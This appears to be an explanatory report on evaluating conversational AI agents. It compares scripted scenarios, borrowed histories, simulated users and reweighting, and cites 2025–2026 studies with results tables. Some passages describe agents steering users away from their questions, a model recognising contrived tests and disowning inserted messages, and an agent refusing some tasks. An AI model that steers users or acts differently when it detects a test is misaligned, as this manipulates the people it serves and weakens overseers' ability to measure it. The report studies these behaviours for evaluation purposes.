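The left-hand sum is the error from testing the wrong mix of situations. The right-hand sum is the error from measuring the wrong failure rates, and it is zero for X and Y because the example assumes that each fails as often in a given kind of situation on the test as in use.

### Why developers keep using them

Fixed scenarios let testers study situations that rarely occur. A request that comes up once in 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 unscripted conversations, but a tester who writes the request can present it 300 times in an afternoon.

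Fixed scenarios can also be repeated exactly. If a developer changes a model and its score on the same scenarios moves by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the model. Two agents that take the same test also face the same difficulties. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists these strengths of static benchmarks, and *One Battle After Another* (2025) makes a similar case for scripted conversations, although both go on to argue that such tests miss how an agent behaves in interaction.

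A scripted test sometimes loses very little information compared with a live one. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compares translation systems in scripted and live six-turn conversations. Only 4 of 12 comparisons differed significantly, all in favor of the live version, and the scripts cost far less to run. Translation is probably a favorable case for scripts, since an interpreter has little influence over what the speakers discuss next.

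### Histories the agent would not have written

Many conversational tests give a model a transcript and score its next reply. A person or another model usually wrote the earlier replies, and the quality of those replies affects what the tested model writes.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured this effect in role-playing, where a model plays a character. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds and produced two versions of the character's side, one in specific, natural language and one in generic, repetitive language, while keeping the user's messages and the plot fixed. Four models continued both versions, and a judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

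| Model | After the well-written history | After the poorly written history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 |

Sonnet and Gemini swapped places, but their scores after the poor history differ by only 0.01, so the swap means little. More importantly, the poor history lowered DeepSeek's score by 0.57 points and GPT-5.1's by only 0.10. The tester's choice of history therefore unintentionally affects how large the gaps between models look.

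The judge might have rated any reply higher if it followed good writing. To check, Zhu and colleagues kept the replies the same and swapped the histories that the judge saw. The same reply scored slightly lower after the better history, so the models did write better replies when they continued the better history.

A flawless history can also inflate a model's scores. *CONFETTI* (2025) tests how models call software functions during a conversation, and supplies the correct earlier replies at every turn. The paper warns that a model can pick up the style and pattern of calls from these replies and so score higher on later turns. In use, a model that makes a mistake on the third turn has to continue from that mistake on the fourth. Like recordings of a good driver, which rarely show the car near a ditch, the test leaves out the situations that follow a model's own mistakes.

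Testing assistants on conversations that another model held can also lead engineers to choose the wrong system. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants remember users whose circumstances change. A simulated user reveals facts over a long series of conversations, and the assistant then answers questions that depend on them. A memory score of 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to having all the facts at hand. Each assistant answered the questions once after its own conversations and once after processing GPT-4.1's.

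Nine of ten memory setups changed rank between the two versions. The setup that scored highest on its own conversations, at 0.291, scored 0.253 on the borrowed ones and fell to fourth place. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the scores were close together and there were only 20 simulated users. An engineer who relied on the borrowed conversations would have picked a setup that scored 0.275 on its own conversations, a small loss. Of eight language models tested without a separate memory system, six kept their rank, though Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 0.269 to 0.204. Cheng and colleagues suggest that memory systems are more sensitive because what they store depends closely on how they converse.

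Conversely, a model's own replies can cause failures that would not show up in a clean transcript. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models tasks in pieces over several messages, then replayed the same user messages with all the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale.

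Some effects are much larger than the average. The researchers took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the outcome in 63.7% of these conversations. That figure overstates the benefit, because each conversation got about six attempts and the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. But on a subset with one model, replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation.

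In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for code that used one method of analyzing data and later asked for another method instead. The model carried a setting over from its earlier code, which introduced a bug. The paper's main result depended on whose replies were in the history. Removing the tested model's own replies often made little difference to the quality of the next answer, while removing replies recorded in public chat logs modestly lowered it.

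Models also often recognize contrived tests. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted misbehavior into Claude Opus 4.5's history and asked whether it had written those messages. It denied writing them in 88% of cases.

### What a script cannot follow

A test scenario with a perfectly realistic history still fixes which situations the agent has been in, so it can't measure how often the agent would reach them itself. Suppose agent X fails in 20% of unfamiliar situations and 1% of familiar ones, and an update cuts its time in unfamiliar situations from 50% to 5% without changing either rate. Its failure rate in use falls from 10.5% to 1.95%, but its failure rate on a test split evenly between the two kinds of situation stays at 10.5%. The reverse update would multiply failures in use by more than five, again without changing the test result.

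A scripted user also asks the same next question whatever the agent answers. If the agent tries to change the subject, the next question returns to the original one. A grader can count these attempts but can't tell whether a real user would have gone along. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their replays, where the user's messages stay the same whatever the model says. A reply that gets a real user to say something may also affect them beyond the next message. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points to research in which people's own behavior changed their later beliefs and attitudes.

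Tests that let a conversation continue produce different results from tests of single answers. In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), eleven coding agents tried to fix software bugs for a simulated developer, who revealed more about the problem from turn to turn. The table shows the share of 72 tasks that the four leading agents had solved by each point in the conversation.

| Agent | Within 1 turn | Within 3 turns | Within 8 turns |
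|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 58.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% |

GPT-6-Astra went from last of the four to first. Its final gap with Fable 5.1 is only four tasks, and Fable 5.1 refused some tasks, which counted as failures. The first-turn gap of 14 tasks is more substantial. The change in order alone doesn't show steering, since an agent can move up by making good use of what the user volunteers. But the simulated developer answers direct questions before raising anything else, so an agent can get the facts it needs by asking good questions, a skill that a single-message test could not measure.

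Safety tests show similar differences. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scores models on isolated requests and on continuing conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place on isolated requests to first in conversation, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

In *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests models as AI companions, 84% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe did so after the opening reply. A test of opening replies alone would therefore miss most failures. However, the result doesn't show that conversations become riskier as they continue, because if every reply carried the same small risk, about six-sevenths of the failures, or 86%, would begin after the first reply.

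Adaptive testers can also search for failures by choosing each message based on the previous answer. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found failures at average rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on three tasks where existing fixed conversation tests found few or none. Such a search shows that a bad situation exists, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary users would end up there, because they aren't looking for it.

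Memory complicates testing further, because an assistant that remembers its users has a different starting point with each one. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask benchmark questions through their own accounts. The same question could get markedly different answers in different users' sessions and from a model with no memory. Some of what an assistant remembers comes from conversations it helped to direct, so its past steering can affect its answer even to a standard question.

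### Are simulated users realistic enough?

In a live test, the agent needs someone to talk to. Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a user simulator, a model that plays the user. The agent can influence what happens next, but the result depends on how the simulator reacts.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same customer-service agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

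The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. They gave more details at once, were more polite and seldom pushed back when something went wrong. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29% of people's, and about half were polite, compared with 15% of people's. But the people were also playing a part, and someone whose flight had really been canceled might be even less patient.

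Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) made a more general comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They gave 24 simulators the goals of real chatbot users and compared the simulators' behavior with the users', using a measure that is zero when the mix of behaviors is identical. On coding tasks, the closest simulator scored 0.246, while two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028. The gap was larger on writing tasks. Most simulators also resembled one another, so testing an agent with several of them may add less variety than a developer expects.

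Attempts to narrow the gap have had mixed results:

- Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for realism fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7.
- Mehri and colleagues combined simulators with different habits, which came closer to the real mix of users than either simulator alone.
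- Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, improved the written description of the user that a simulator receives. They simulated a conversation, compared it with the real one and revised the description. A judge model's rating of how faithfully the simulator reproduced the user rose from 3.41 out of 10 to 4.93 after one revision and 6.10 after ten.
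- Zhu and colleagues, who ran the role-playing experiment, trained a separate simulator on roughly 800 messages from each of five volunteers. When a judge model had to pick the human's message from a pair, it chose the simulator's 56% of the time, compared with 18% for a model that had only a prompt.

The volunteers' simulators come closest to passing for the people they imitate, but all five volunteers had chatted with the same model. Their simulators then talked to that model and 15 others. If one of the 15 steered in a way the original model never did, the simulator would have no record of how its volunteer reacts to such steering. Zhu and colleagues likewise do not assume the recorded chats cover every reaction a person might have.

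Excessive compliance is the most damaging flaw a simulator can have in a study of steering, and it can distort the result in either direction. A simulator that accepts whatever the agent suggests will exaggerate steering. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, users followed about 43% of the suggestions. Suppose an agent makes three suggestions in a row, each leading further from the opening question. If users accept each one independently at that rate, 8% will follow all three, while a simulator that accepts 90% of suggestions will follow all three 73% of the time.

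A simulator that follows its instructions too strictly will hide the agent's steering. If it is told to return a pair of shoes, it may keep asking about the shoes when a real customer would have accepted a voucher and left. A simulator that states its problem perfectly and never gets annoyed also gives the agent no awkward situation to steer away from.

In one version of their test, Wu and colleagues simulated a developer who always described the bug precisely and had the right idea about its cause. Only 19% of the real coding sessions they examined opened that way, and fewer than 1% stayed that way for five turns on the same issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the four agents scored between 0.020 and 0.076 higher with this ideal user than with one whose clarity varied as real developers' does. The fourth agent, Kimi-K3, scored 0.042 lower. An ideal user can therefore change how agents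 compare with each other, as well as make the test easier.

A developer who wants to measure steering should check whether simulated users accept an offer, return to their original question or leave about as often as real people do. A simulator can have a good average score for realism and still get these rates wrong.

### Correcting the mix with arithmetic

Developers who already have test results or logs can try to correct the mix of situations without running new conversations. They give each recorded situation the weight

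d(s) / w(s)

which is its share in use divided by its share in the data. A situation that is twice as common in use as in the data counts double.

On an even test of 1,000 situations, agent X fails in 5 of the 500 familiar ones and 100 of the 500 unfamiliar ones. In use, 95% of its situations are familiar, so each of those gets a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each unfamiliar one gets 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The corrected failure rate is

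(1.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) / 1,000 = 1.95%

This is exactly right, but only because the developer already knew where X spends its time, which the test did not measure. The correction also can't fix failure rates that come from unrealistic histories.

Correcting in the other direction is much less precise. Suppose the company has 1,000 logged situations from X's use and wants to know how X would do if half of them were unfamiliar. The log contains only 50 unfamiliar situations, so each one counts ten times. The expected number of failures among them is 10, but it could easily be 5 or 15. Those counts would give estimated failure rates of about 5.5% and 15.5%, when the true rate is 10.5%.

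If developers weight whole conversations, the problem grows with the length of the conversation, because a conversation's weight is the product of the weights of the agent's replies. If a new version is twice as likely as the old one to give each of ten logged replies, that conversation gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and can outweigh nearly everything else in the log.

When a situation never occurs in the data, its share is zero and its weight is undefined. If X had avoided unfamiliar situations completely, its logged failure rate would be 1%. Its failure rate on an even mix could be anything from 0.5%, if it never fails in unfamiliar situations, to 50.5%, if it always does. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

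Developers can fill the gap with a model's estimate, but the estimate is least reliable where they need it. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes this difficulty for assistants that learn from logged dialogues. The number of possible histories and questions is effectively unlimited, so a learner must estimate the value of questions that nobody in the log asked. MOReL handled the same problem by treating unknown actions as traps, which is prudent for a robot but doesn't tell a tester how often the agent would fail. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) states more generally that data the model did not generate usually cannot, on their own, determine the risk of its behavior in use.

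### Three kinds of run

The two factors in the formula for F need different tests. Free runs can measure d(s), the share of time an agent spends in each situation, and fixed scenarios can measure f(s), its failure rate there. More live runs should start in situations the agent normally avoids, because free runs provide the least evidence about them and a history the agent didn't produce is most likely to mislead there.

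A developer would first sort situations into classes by what the user needs, with a leftover class for anything nobody foresaw. In the free runs, users bring a realistic mix of requests, and the course of the conversation isn't fixed in advance. Measuring a 5% share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent situations, and more in practice because situations in the same conversation resemble one another. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking and main conclusions hold.

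The fixed scenarios would include enough examples of every class, even those that are rare in the free runs. All agents would take the same scenarios, so the developer could compare their abilities and detect a real loss of skill after an update.

For the remaining runs, the developer has to put the agent into a situation it avoids without writing the agent's side of the conversation. An opening message from the user is often enough. Cheng and colleagues start each session with a prepared message that reveals something about the user, then let the conversation run freely. Wu and colleagues fix the opening bug report in the same way. If a situation arises only late in a conversation, the developer can save the few free runs that reached it and restart each from that point many times. If no free run reached it, a borrowed history may be the only option. The developer can then estimate how much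 borrowing distorts the result by comparing borrowed histories with the agent's own in situations where both exist.

These runs should record how often the agent fails and also how soon it leaves the situation. Suppose agent X fails in 20% of unfamiliar situations in the fixed scenarios but in 30% when the history contains its own earlier replies. With 5% of its time in such situations, the forecast for ordinary use becomes

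0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

If a product recall leads every user to ask an unfamiliar question and refuse to drop it, the forecast is 30%. A company deciding whether to release X needs both numbers.

*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) combines replay with live runs to test routers, programs that choose which language model should answer each message. One part replays 3,996 recorded conversations in which nine models have each answered every turn, so a rating is available for whichever model the router picks. In the live part, a simulated user reads each reply and then writes another question or leaves. All routers start from the same tasks and talk to the same simulated user, so differences between their results can include the effects of their choices on later questions.

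After release, the company can compare the forecast with its logs for each class of situation. Suppose X fails in 3.9% of situations instead of the forecast 2.45%, and spends 10% of its time in unfamiliar situations instead of 5%. At the measured failure rates, that change in the mix accounts for the whole difference (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%). X is no worse at answering than the tests indicated, so the company should check whether its simulated users followed X's suggestions more readily than real users do.
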